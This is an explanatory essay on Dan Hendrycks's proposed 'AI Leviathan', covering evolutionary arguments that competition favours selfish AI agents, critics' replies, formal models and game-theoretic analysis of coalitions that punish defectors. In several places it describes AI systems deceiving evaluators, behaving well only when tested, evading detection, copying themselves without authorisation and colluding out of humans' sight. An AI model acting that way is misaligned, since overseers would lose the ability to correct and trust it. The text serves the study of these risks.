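# Dan Hendrycks's proposal for an AI Leviathan

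## Why Hendrycks expects competition to produce selfish AIs

The AI Leviathan is a coalition of AI systems, with humans taking part, that would restrain any AI that exploits others or tries to seize power. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) as one of several remedies for a danger he sees in competition among companies and armies to use the most effective AI agents. These are AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions with little step-by-step human direction. Most of the paper is about this danger.

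Natural selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies come to make up more of a population, whether or not they have genes. Hendrycks argues that it may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise steer that development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are right, the most influential AI agents will probably have little regard for humans. Even if some developers build considerate agents, on this argument those agents will lose out to the others.

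### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish agents

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection to act on a population. Its members must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). Fitness here means how much people or machines copy, imitate or keep using a variant compared with its rivals.

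Hendrycks expects AIs to vary because companies, armies and private users want different things and will adapt their agents accordingly. Retention requires only that new AIs resemble earlier ones. Developers modify earlier systems, agents may imitate or design other agents, and even a model trained from scratch reuses architectures and datasets that worked before. Some AIs will also be fitter than others, because products that sell well attract imitators. Being useful helps an AI spread, but so does seeming useful or being difficult to switch off.

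These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks applies the same test to languages, car designs and musical genres, none of which anyone fears. What they imply for a given trait depends on a further quantity, which appears in the Price equation, a general description of evolutionary change that he cites to show that the logic needs no biology. For a trait z and fitness f, with f̄ as average fitness:

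change in average z = Cov(f / f̄, z) + average change in z from parent to offspring

The first term, a covariance, is positive when carriers of the trait spread faster than average. The second covers whatever alters in the copying.

Hendrycks gives an example of how the first term could work against humans. Firms give their agents broad goals along with side-constraints such as "don't break the law". A less responsible firm weakens this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent has all the options of a strict agent plus a few illegal ones. It may seldom use them, but it does better when a crime would be profitable and go unnoticed, so other firms copy it. As a made-up example, suppose the looser agents start as half the population and multiply 10 percent faster than the strict ones in each round of copying. After 25 rounds they make up about 92 percent of the population, even though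 nobody intended this. If developers instead catch and withdraw enough looser agents that they multiply 10 percent slower than the strict ones, their share falls to about 7 percent, and Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases.

By "selfish" Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whatever the agent's intentions, if it has any. His examples include the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an ant to the top of a blade of grass where a grazing animal will eat it, and male lions, which kill cubs fathered by other males so that the mother will mate again sooner. Neither animal acts out of malice. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless is selfish by this definition even if it has no concept of a human. An AI that is generous to other AIs and indifferent to people usually counts as selfish too, since it helps carriers of information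 like its own. The definition is broad enough to cover both replacing a typist and deceiving an overseer, and competition could favour the first without favouring the second.

Evolution also produced altruism, as when vampire bats feed hungry neighbours or people help strangers. Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms behind such altruism could protect humans, and concludes that they will not. Direct reciprocity, helping someone who will return the favour, lasts only while humans have something worth returning. Reciprocity through reputation fails for the same reason, just as people rarely bargain with ravens. Kin selection favours helping relatives when the benefit to them, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's own loss. (Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but the error does not affect his argument.) It would not protect humans, who are more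 closely related to cows than to any AI. Group selection, in which cooperative groups beat uncooperative ones, would protect humans only if groups of humans and AIs outcompeted groups of AIs alone, and he expects the reverse once AIs surpass people at most tasks. All these mechanisms could still lead AIs to cooperate with one another, which a Leviathan would need them to do.

The argument shows at most that AIs would stop benefiting from kindness to humans, but they might remain kind anyway. Evolved mechanisms often produce behaviour that brings no advantage, as when people go to great trouble to help animals that will never help them in return. AIs that learned to treat humans well while humans were useful might keep the habit, particularly if lasting institutions had grown up around it. A disposition to treat other AIs well might also be general enough to extend to humans. Hendrycks could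 answer that selection will quickly eliminate such habits, since he thinks many AI generations could pass within minutes. But the speed depends on how much the habits disadvantage AIs and how strong the competition is, and he doesn't estimate either.

### Why good goals for each agent may not be enough

Hendrycks argues that even if developers learned to give any single agent exactly the right goal, that goal might go unfulfilled once many agents act at the same time. He calls this problem goal subordination.

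Part of the problem is that parts of the same organization can pursue conflicting goals. In 2010, the US Department of Agriculture ran a campaign to get Americans to eat more cheese while another federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration, was urging them to eat less saturated fat. Similarly, an AI with a large task may divide it among other AIs. Each receives only an approximation of the original goal and may have its own aims, including staying in operation.

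Agents can also defeat a goal that they all share. Every fisher wants the fish to survive, but each does best by catching as many as possible. The economist Thomas Schelling showed with a simple model that neighbourhoods can become sharply segregated even when every resident wants some diversity. In Hendrycks's most alarming example, military commanders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but certain defeat if they hold back while the enemy does not. Commanders on both sides may well take the risk, which makes a catastrophe that neither side wants more likely.

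He concludes from this that someone must shape how agents interact, and he turns to institutions, namely government regulation and the Leviathan. This conclusion does not depend on natural selection, because perfectly obedient agents that each serve a different owner could still empty the fishing grounds.

### Breeders and wild populations

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make the most developed objection to the evolutionary premise. They accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, but breeders choose which dogs have puppies, and dogs that attack people usually have none, so selection has made dogs mostly meek. Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and they argue that this applies to AI systems because people decide which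 ones to build, release and discard. They say Hendrycks conflates two senses of "natural selection". In their view, AIs evolve in the minimal sense, which includes dog breeding, but the prediction that they will become selfish depends on a narrower sense, in which no one chooses what reproduces.

Boudry and Friederich think that people still guide the selection of AIs when firms compete. Aviation and nuclear power both grew safer in competitive industries, because passengers, regulators and courts made accidents expensive. Boudry and Friederich concede that the comparison is imperfect, because AI has far more uses than a reactor and engineers do not understand deep learning systems as well as they understand aeroplanes. They also warn that a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since an army can breed a lethal machine on purpose. They do agree with Hendrycks that if AIs came to reproduce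 without supervision and compete for resources, as feral animals do, selection could well produce domineering agents that resist being switched off.

In an appendix, Hendrycks had anticipated the point about breeding. He replies that people who select AIs under competition can't choose what they would ideally want. They pick whatever keeps them in business, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". This is a fair description of the constraint, but it doesn't establish which traits competition favours. If customers pay for obedience, competition will push firms to make obedient AIs. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry 2025), a shorter statement of the objection, makes the same point about rival states, which want weapons that kill the enemy, not ones that turn on their makers. Hendrycks's reply works best where what the buyer wants conflicts with what everyone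 else needs, as in his example of a firm that would rather not know how its agent makes money.

His second reply is that agents that can tell when someone is watching may behave well during tests and keep their selfish tendencies, much as human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without getting rid of it. Boudry and Friederich find this close to circular, because an agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. Their objection is good if selfishness means a motive, but weaker if it means a kind of behaviour, as it does for Hendrycks, because an agent that happens to mislead its testers will spread whether or not it had a motive to mislead them.

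### Asking for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution in 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions from verbal argument alone, although biology and economics have many formal models he could have used. Cowen wanted any such model to include the fact that people will, at least early on, spread the AIs that please them, and that most people do not want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to include people's ability to use contracts that reward good work, as employers do with human agents who might shirk, and to stop investing in AIs that shirk.

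Models of roughly this kind now exist, and they partly support each side. Kenneth Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that AIs design their successors while humans decide how much computing power each line of descent receives. This allocation defines fitness, so humans control fitness completely. Average fitness need not rise, and in some cases falls to zero, because designs keep branching and never return to an earlier state. But it converges on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. When Harris extends the model so that AIs can also raise their fitness by deceiving human evaluators, evolution selects for both deception and genuine usefulness. As a remedy, he suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment.

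This bears on Cowen's first assumption. Even if people spread only the AIs that please them, they may end up with AIs that are merely good at pleasing. But Harris's model leaves out communication between AIs, so it cannot show what a coalition of them would change.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models humans and AIs as two interacting populations. In the model, selection can sustain a mixture of aligned behaviour, which benefits humans, and self-directed behaviour, but only if humans direct their efforts to restore AI lineages towards the aligned ones and the lineages continue to depend on those efforts. If the targeting falls below a minimum accuracy, selection favours no alignment at all, even when AIs cannot restore themselves. Control over AI reproduction is therefore not enough if humans cannot tell which AIs are aligned.

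Some experimental evidence also supports Hendrycks's suspicion that selection for one trait brings others along with it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) placed agents built on large language models in an artificial market that rewarded either accuracy or low computing use, and replaced bankrupt agents with new ones. The agents developed undesirable traits that neither market directly rewarded. But the experimenters built the market to satisfy Lewontin's conditions, and nobody in it selected for good conduct, whereas Boudry and Friederich say real developers do.

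### How close AIs are to going feral

Boudry still makes this objection, with one concession. His May 2026 Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and its longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, respond to *Evolvable AI* (2026), by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. They similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without humans, but they think current research is edging towards the second. Boudry disagrees. Models that anyone can download and modify have many breeders with different tastes, as medieval crops had, and he thinks this makes them less likely to converge on one selfish type. He finds it plausible that some AIs will eventually reproduce in the wild, through accident or malice, and that attempts to wipe them out would favour the hardiest, as antibiotics do with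 bacteria. He expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, but no catastrophe.

In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AIs can judge only outward behaviour and will miss rare disastrous failures. They also noted that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting, and have copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They granted that evolution did not cause this. Even so, such copying makes the gap between tame and feral AIs seem smaller than Boudry suggests.

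His latest essay, *What Does AI Want?* (2026), supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, but it holds that present systems have no drives of their own and that a deployed model's future propagation does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. The last claim is hard to reconcile with Harris's result. If the approval of evaluators or customers decides which designs have successors, propagation can depend on how well a model deceives them.

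The remaining dispute is mostly about how strong the pressure towards selfishness is, and Hendrycks says that the intensity of selection is the open question. He expects it to be high if AIs adapt fast, if there are many different kinds, and if economic or international competition is fierce. Weaker selection would reduce the need for a Leviathan. Where humans control which AIs spread, and can tell good conduct from an imitation of it, testing and regulation can remove badly behaved AIs without a coalition of AIs. Goal subordination would still leave conflicts and races among obedient agents. The case for a coalition is stronger where humans have already lost control over copying. In a passage that doesn't discuss Hendrycks's proposal, Boudry supports something like part of it when he says that docile, well-aligned AIs will have to hunt down feral ones.

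## What an AI Leviathan is and what it is not

In Hendrycks's 2023 paper, an AI Leviathan is a multitude of AI agents that "delegate their power in exchange for protection and order". The agents have differing goals, and they band together against defectors, which exploit the cooperation of others instead of returning it. Hendrycks describes the members as AIs and humans who consent to have the Leviathan represent them, and he says the coalition cannot be fully independent of people. He offers it as one answer to goal subordination. His proposal is more political than Boudry's picture, in which docile AIs would hunt feral ones on behalf of their owners, much as guard dogs do.

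An AI Leviathan is a coalition of AIs meant to stop any single AI from dominating the rest. The name might suggest one enormous AI that rules the others, which is close to the opposite of the proposal. Hendrycks writes that a Leviathan works only as long as no single agent is stronger than all the others combined.

Hendrycks doesn't say what "power" the agents hand over, which might be computing resources, access to networks or the freedom to retaliate on their own. He also doesn't say whether members may leave or who decides that an agent has defected. He does say that developers should build the technical means for AIs with different goals to cooperate transparently before those means are needed, because unsafe design choices are hard to undo later. His example is the internet, which began as an academic tool without security in mind and which engineers have been patching for decades.

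### Hobbes's sovereign and Boehm's foragers

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of the English civil wars. He argued that people without a common power over them live in a state of nature, where everyone has reason to strike first. Even the strong are not safe, since the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. To escape, each person agrees with every other to hand the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, and to treat the acts of this sovereign as his own. This covenant is among the subjects, and the sovereign promises nothing in return, so nothing he does can break it and they have no right to depose him. They keep the right to defend their own lives, and they owe him obedience only as long as he can protect them.

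Hendrycks fears that AIs with clashing goals would create an "anarchic free-for-all" like Hobbes's state of nature, and he borrows Hobbes's idea of exchanging power for protection. But he describes Hobbes's Leviathan as a collective that holds a monopoly on the legitimate use of violence, which is closer to the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state. His description also leaves out the sovereign. For Hobbes, a crowd becomes a single body only when one representative acts for all of it.

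The mechanism comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Among capuchin monkeys and many other primates, the strongest male eats first and takes the mates he wants. But in many small human societies, no adult man can give orders to the others. In a 1993 article, Boehm searched ethnographers' accounts of several dozen such societies to see what happened to people who tried to give orders. He found that followers kept watch on their leaders and pushed back when they became overbearing. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group as a whole dominates anyone who would otherwise dominate it.

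The sanctions he listed range from mild to lethal. People criticise or ridicule a man who acts superior, and they ignore his orders. If this fails, they may depose him, move away from him, drive him out or kill him. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, people belittle even a large kill so that the hunter won't grow proud.

Anthropologists have disputed how deliberately foragers maintain equality. James Woodburn argued in 1982 that equality among some foragers rests largely on their circumstances: they own little, everyone has weapons, and anyone can walk away from a bully. Boehm answered such explanations by pointing out that egalitarian behaviour occurs in very different environments. David Erdal and Andrew Whiten, responding to Boehm in 1994, agreed that foragers resist domination but doubted that "reversed hierarchy" was the right description. They thought equality results from each individual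 resisting on his own account. If they are right, developers might do better to build that resistance into each AI than to organise a standing coalition.

The evidence is also limited, because Boehm relied on scattered reports, often by people who had gone to study something else, and it is hard to infer a group's intentions from an anecdote about an execution. The equality was often only among grown men. A group can keep its full members equal while dominating everyone else, which is an uncomfortable precedent for humans in a coalition made up mostly of AIs.

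Hendrycks says only that Boehm's mechanism has similarities to Hobbes's Leviathan. However, Hobbes's subjects end their conflicts by accepting a ruler they cannot remove, whereas Boehm's foragers remove anyone who behaves like a ruler. Most of what Hendrycks writes fits Boehm better, including the condition that no one agent outweigh the rest. A coalition able to police a large population of AIs would presumably need a standing body to judge who had defected. The members would have a sovereign if they couldn't overrule that body, and if they could, they would need a substitute for the familiarity that makes ridicule and desertion work in a camp of a few dozen people.

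### Railton on where authority comes from

Hendrycks claims that a Leviathan is the best protection against an AI that is already malicious, citing lectures that the philosopher Peter Railton gave at Oxford. In the last lecture, Railton (2022) asked how self-driving cars and other artificial agents could coexist. If cars at a junction all try to go first, they will block it. Railton treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate (three units each in his version) than if both defect (one unit each).

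Purely self-interested players get stuck at one unit. Railton thinks Hobbes showed a way out through agents that Railton calls "reasonable". Such an agent cooperates first, without any guarantee that the other player will do the same. Because the agent gives something up by doing this, the other player can believe the signal, and a reasonable player will cooperate in return. Railton concludes that cooperation among the agents creates the authority over them, "not the other way around".

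This would help reconcile Hendrycks's two sources, since a Leviathan could then grow out of cooperation among equals without a ruler to start it. This reading of Hobbes is open to question, because he also wrote that whoever performs first, with no power to enforce the bargain, betrays himself to his enemy. Railton relies on other passages, in which Hobbes tells people to seek peace and to repay a free gift with gratitude.

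Railton also describes who the members would be. He expects the first superintelligence to be a community of humans and AIs, somewhat like the scientific community but much larger. Such a community would have an interest in stopping any one member from becoming a "monolith" that threatened the rest, and it could draw on more varied ways of thinking than the monolith could. He admits that he knows of no way to guarantee that a monolith won't emerge. In an interview with Katrien Devolder (2022), he added that other AIs could be allies of humans against a dominant AI, because they couldn't achieve their own goals under it. He compared this to protection against dictators, which he thinks depends on an alert population that can mobilise, because the government itself enforces regulations. Hendrycks makes much the same comparison.

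However, Railton gives human regulators a larger role at the start. He suggests that they inspect and license AI agents, and certify that the agents' goals make them reasonable in his sense, until a critical mass of agents can trust one another.

Maximilian Kiener, in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, objects that the parties to a social contract normally have interests, trust each other and hold each other to account, and that AIs do none of these things in the usual sense. A computer that crashes lets you down, for example, but it doesn't betray you as a friend would by failing to turn up on moving day. On interests, Railton replies that events can advance or set back an AI's objectives, whether or not it feels anything. That is probably enough for a Leviathan, because an agent whose objectives would fail under a dominant AI has a reason to resist it. Accountability is harder because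 the other members could cut off a defector but would need some way of checking what it had done, which may be why Hendrycks asks for transparent cooperation.

### Singletons, regulators and treaties

A singleton, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, is a single agent or body with lasting power over all others. A single AI or a world government could be a singleton, and a Leviathan with many members might become one if it acted as a unit and nobody could resist it. A Leviathan differs from a singleton because its members stay separate, with their own goals and enough combined strength to check any one of them. This difference depends on how power is spread among the members, so a Leviathan could become a singleton without anyone changing its rules.

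Hendrycks treats government regulation as a remedy separate from a Leviathan, and he models it on aviation regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new aircraft's design before it enters service, and it reviews later changes and updates its rules as it learns. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in twenty years. Hendrycks warns that aviation rules followed crashes, and he wants AI rules to come before disasters. Such regulation binds developers by law, much of it before a product is in use, whereas a Leviathan would act on the AIs themselves, including ones that had already gone wrong. Hendrycks supports both, because he thinks laws matter little when nobody can enforce them.

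Human institutions for regulating AI are still at an early stage. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). In early December, the US Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

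Treaties address the competition itself. If states agree to limit a technology, each has less reason to race the others, and the pressure that favours ruthless agents weakens. Hendrycks points to existing agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) later proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival states sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. This partly resembles the arrangement among Boehm's foragers, but the members are states that deter one another without handing power to a common body.

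Hendrycks closes the 2023 paper with three practical suggestions, and the Leviathan isn't one of them. He recommends supporting research on AI safety. He advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, and against building AIs that can suffer or that would deserve rights. He also urges companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove competitive pressure. The advice on rights is in tension with the idea of a Leviathan. Hendrycks wants humans to remain free to decide which AIs spread, but the coalition offers its members protection, and he doesn't say whether that includes protection from humans.

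Hendrycks has since used "Leviathan" more loosely as well. His 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, defines a Leviathan as "a powerful entity" that can control or influence other actors, and suggests that governments fit the description. A single dominant AI would fit it too, so picturing one is understandable. But when he discusses AI specifically, he still writes of groups of AIs inside the Leviathan, so he seems to have kept the coalition in mind.

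Samuel Hammond uses the phrase differently in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series published by the Foundation for American Innovation. His "AI Leviathan" is a global singleton that restores order through surveillance. He writes about how human states will cope with AI, and in the third part his ideal is a "constrained" Leviathan that balances central and decentralised power.

### Three borderline cases

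Suppose a company runs a thousand AI monitors, all copies of the same model, to shut down any of its other agents that misbehave. This isn't a Leviathan, because the monitors have one owner and one set of goals, though it may be a sensible precaution. Similarly, Railton says that if a superintelligence split itself into many agents, they might work together as harmoniously as ants but would lack the diversity of independent agents. Hendrycks notes in an appendix that a competitor may find one weakness that all clones share. A trick that fools one of the company's monitors will therefore probably fool the rest.

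A state agency that uses AIs to catch and disable lawbreaking AIs would count as a Leviathan in the textbook's loose sense, and Hobbes would have recognised it as one. Under the 2023 definition, it would be ordinary regulation that uses AI, because the agency gets its power from the state and its AIs have not delegated any to it. It would come closer to meeting that definition if it depended on many other organisations' AIs, and if those AIs or their owners could refuse to help.

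The nearest fit to an AI Leviathan is a group of AIs from rival companies that notice a rogue agent and jointly isolate it, refusing its messages, payments and requests for computing power. The AIs have different owners and goals, and their sanction resembles one used by the foragers Boehm describes. But Hobbes observed that people who unite against a common enemy tend to fall out once the enemy is gone, so agents that act together once have formed only an alliance. A Leviathan would need an arrangement that outlasts the emergency and involves people. Such a group meets Hendrycks's definition if the companies' staff help set the terms and can see what their agents agree to. If the agents arrange it secretly among themselves, the companies will have trouble distinguishing it from collusion, even if the isolated agent was dangerous.

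## How a coalition of AIs could make selfishness unprofitable

AIs from rival companies can stop a rogue agent by cutting it off, but Hendrycks hopes that a Leviathan would also influence how the whole AI population evolves. He writes that it could let AIs "domesticate other AIs". For this to work, selfish behaviour has to put the variants showing it at enough of a disadvantage that they spread more slowly than the others. Developers could achieve the same by withdrawing badly behaved agents. In a Leviathan, other AIs would catch many of these agents, and they could continue where humans are too slow or have lost control.

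### From catching a cheat to changing what people copy

Hendrycks's proposal implies several steps that he doesn't list. Suppose agents from many companies trade with one another, and one of them takes payment for goods it never delivers. Its victims first have to notice that the missing deliveries all trace to the same agent. They then have to establish that it cheated them, since a broken payment system might look much the same. Next they have to act together, because the cheat can find other customers if only one victim stops trading with it, but its business collapses if most of the market does.

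A cheating agent's losses also have to influence which agents people copy. A company may run thousands of agents on one model, and shutting down one agent leaves the model unchanged. The company has reason to change the model, and its rivals have reason not to imitate it, only if the cheating costs more than it brings in. A coalition could therefore refuse to deal with any agent that uses the model until the company fixes it. This would punish many agents that had cheated nobody, and their customers, but punishing only the agent that was caught might not affect selection.

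Sanctions can also give offenders a way to regain their standing. In the simulated market of *Institutional AI* (2026), agents under enforcement receive notices of their status (clear, under review, penalised or rehabilitated) and guidance on how to recover. A company whose model had lost its customers would have more reason to repair the model if it could win them back.

All this requires agents to know whom they are dealing with and what that agent has done before. If AI agents start trading with one another before they have identities that are hard to forge, an agent that the coalition expels can return under a new name. This is a practical reason to build the means of transparent cooperation early, as Hendrycks urges with his comparison to the internet. Early email had no such identities, so anyone could put any name in the sender's line, and engineers who later added checks had to keep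 them compatible with a vast number of systems that had none.

Hendrycks also suggests using neural networks to inspect other neural networks for dangerous functions, which might let a coalition act before any harm occurs. He doesn't expect such methods to be foolproof. For example, an agent that wrongly believed its plan was safe for humans could pass an honesty check and still mislead its inspectors.

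### The Pacifist's dilemma

Hendrycks's 2025 textbook uses the Pacifist's dilemma, from psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, to show how punishment changes incentives. Two agents each choose to stay peaceful or attack. If both stay peaceful, each gains 5 points. If one attacks a peaceful agent, the attacker gains 10 and the victim loses 100. If both attack, each loses 50. A Leviathan then fines aggressors 15 points for a victory and 200 for taking part in a war.

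| An agent's choice | Payoff if the other is peaceful | Payoff if the other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful | 5 | −100 |
| Attack, with no Leviathan | 10 | −50 |
| Attack, with a Leviathan | −5 | −250 |

(The textbook's first table gives 105 for mutual peace. This is presumably a slip, since there would be no dilemma if peace paid 105 and victory only 10, and its second table gives 5.)

Without a Leviathan, attacking is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Both agents therefore attack and lose 50 points each, though each would have gained 5 if both had stayed peaceful. The Leviathan's 15-point fine for attacking turns the victor's gain of 10 into a loss of 5, so an agent with a peaceful neighbour now does best by staying peaceful.

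If the fine for war were also 15, an agent under attack would lose 65 points by fighting and 100 by staying peaceful, so an agent that expected an attack would still attack. Two agents that distrusted each other could therefore remain at war even under a Leviathan. The textbook's fine of 200 removes this risk by making war worse than defeat, but an agent that fights in self-defence is fined as much as the one that started the war. A coalition that could tell them apart might compensate the victim instead. With a fine of 15, restoring more than 35 of the victim's 100 lost points would make peace the better choice. Compensation seems closer to the exchange of power for protection that Hendrycks has in mind.

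If people more often copy the kinds of agents that earn higher payoffs, the fine also changes which kinds spread. When nearly all agents are peaceful and there is no Leviathan, an aggressive newcomer earns 10 points while the others earn 5, so its kind multiplies. With a Leviathan, the newcomer loses 5 points and its kind dies out.

### Aggressors that escape detection

The textbook's numbers assume that the Leviathan catches every aggressor. They are easy to extend to a Leviathan that misses some. Let q be the chance that it catches and fines an agent that attacks a peaceful one. The attacker's average payoff is then

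10 − 15q

which is less than the 5 points from peace only if q is greater than one third. If the coalition catches one attacker in four, aggression pays 6.25 and spreads. A heavier fine lowers the threshold, which equals 5 divided by the fine, so with a fine of 50 the coalition needs to catch only slightly more than one in ten. But there is a limit to what it can take from an agent. Once it has deleted the agent or cut it off entirely, it can do no more.

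Selection would also act on q itself. Suppose the coalition catches ordinary aggressors 60 percent of the time but a stealthier variant only 20 percent of the time. Ordinary aggressors average 1 point and die out, while the stealthy ones average 7 and outscore the peaceful agents. As the stealthy variant spreads, q could fall from well above the threshold to below it, even if the coalition remains as good at catching each type as before.

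Hendrycks has the same worry about safety tests, and gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that made its cars look clean during emissions tests. A coalition might have one advantage over testers, because its members would deal with an agent in ordinary business, where the agent can't easily predict which of them will share information about it. Even so, the coalition would have to get better at detecting selfishness as fast as agents got better at hiding it.

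False accusations make aggression harder to deter. If the coalition wrongly fines a peaceful agent with probability e, the agent's expected payoff from peace is 5 − 15e, which is better than aggression only if q − e is greater than 1/3. If the coalition fines peaceful agents as often as aggressors, no fine is large enough to make peace more profitable than aggression.

### Keeping the coalition stronger than the defector

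A coalition must be able to beat a defector as well as identify it, so Hendrycks requires that no agent be stronger than the rest combined. Suppose one AI has 40 percent of the total power and four others have 15 percent each. Together the four outweigh it by 60 to 40, which meets the condition, but if any one of them changes sides, the coalition loses by 45 to 55. AIs with different owners may also coordinate less smoothly than a single agent does. If poor coordination wastes a third of the four's strength, their 60 percent counts for only 40, the same as the single AI's share.

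One reason to change sides is bandwagoning, a term Hendrycks's textbook borrows from international relations for joining a threatening power instead of opposing it. People who attempt a coup may promise rewards to whoever joins them first. Anyone who expects the coup to succeed benefits from joining early, and each person who joins makes success more likely, which persuades others. In the textbook's example, all states might be better off restraining autonomous AIs after one has caused a catastrophe, but the AIs could offer favours to any state that sheltered them.

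The same could happen inside a Leviathan. In the example, the dominant AI needs to win over only one of four members, and each has reason to fear that another will accept its offer first. A coalition with more members, each holding a smaller share of power, would be harder to break up. If the strongest AI had 30 percent and seven others had 10 percent each, three would have to change sides before it had a majority. But Hendrycks warns that power often follows a "long tail" distribution, with a few holding most of it. He adds that weapons let weak people defeat strong ones, but AIs may have few vulnerabilities for weaker AIs to exploit.

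An early experiment with language models produced peace through something like bandwagoning. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, placed nine agents running on GPT-3.5 in a world with little food and land. Each day an agent could farm, trade, rob or give something away. An agent being robbed could resist or concede. If it conceded, it became the robber's permanent subordinate and expected protection in return. In all four baseline runs, every agent eventually submitted to the same ruler. Across 85 runs, many with altered settings, robbery fell from 39 percent of actions before the agents had all submitted to one ruler to about 4 percent afterwards, while farming and trade increased.

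The rules of the simulation partly explain this. A subordinate could not withdraw its submission or refuse its superior's demands, so resistance was bound to fall. The agents' prompts also told them that robbing subordinates would bring no fame. More importantly, authority went to successful robbers, which is the kind of dominance a Leviathan is supposed to prevent. The experiment shows that a sovereign can reduce fighting among simulated agents, but it gives no evidence that weaker agents will unite against a stronger one.

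### Who pays for punishing

Punishing a defector uses computing power, sacrifices trade, and may provoke retaliation, but even agents that did nothing benefit from it. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, call this a second-order dilemma, because each agent would rather leave the enforcement to others. Selection makes the dilemma worse. Suppose that in the Pacifist's dilemma, ten peaceful agents with 5 points each give up 5 points in total to fine an aggressor. If they split the loss equally, each is left with 4.5 points, while a peaceful agent that doesn't contribute keeps 5. Free riders therefore spread at the expense of punishers, until too few punishers remain to deter anyone. The punishers' disadvantage shrinks as aggressors become rare, because there is less to punish, but they never gain an advantage over free riders.

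Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether language models would give up some of their own resources to punish others. Groups of seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each agent also chose every round between a group that let members reward or punish one another and one that didn't. Each token an agent spent on punishment took three from the target.

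Agents running on Llama 3.3 70B almost always chose the group with sanctions and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as the people in an earlier human experiment (18.3). But the Llama agents hardly punished at all, while the people punished more than they rewarded. Agents running on o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, contributed only 5.4 tokens and usually avoided the group with sanctions.

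Rewards could in principle replace punishment. In the Pacifist's dilemma, giving each peaceful agent more than 5 extra points would make peace worth more than victory. However, the coalition would have to spend resources on rewarding every peaceful agent all the time, whereas it spends resources on punishment only when someone attacks.

Agents that do punish may choose the wrong targets. Teo (2026) ran a similar game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, using groups of four agents on Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. The option to punish lowered the agents' final-round contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens out of 20, whereas it raises people's by about 12. At three sizes, the agents that contributed most received the most punishment. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, tended to punish low contributors instead. These models are small and old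 by current standards, and the ones Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used are also old, so newer agents might punish more sensibly.

A possible remedy is to punish agents that fail to punish. In a 1992 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, "moralists" do this, which removes the free riders' advantage. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues tested the idea in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), using eight agents running on Llama 3 70B. The agents repeatedly ate out in groups of four and split the bill, so each could gain by ordering an expensive meal at the others' expense. Each agent's prompt assigned it one of four strategies: act as a moralist, punish only defectors, cooperate without punishing, or defect until punished.

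This experiment comes closer to natural selection than the others, because agents could copy strategies that did well. After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random, and copied the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(own payoff − other's payoff))

It therefore copied an equally successful agent half the time, and one that was 2 points ahead 88 percent of the time. When the experimenters didn't specify how severe punishment should be, defectors took over. When punishing took 1 point from the punisher and 3 or 6 from the target, defection disappeared and the strategies that punished took over.

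This fits the reasoning about fines, but it rests on six simulations of ten rounds each. The agents could also see what everyone had ordered, and none had a strategy of defecting in secret. Moralists can also keep a harmful rule in place as easily as a good one, because they punish everyone who won't enforce it. Boyd and Richerson acknowledged this in the title of their paper, writing that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or Anything Else)".

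### Agents that abuse the enforcement system

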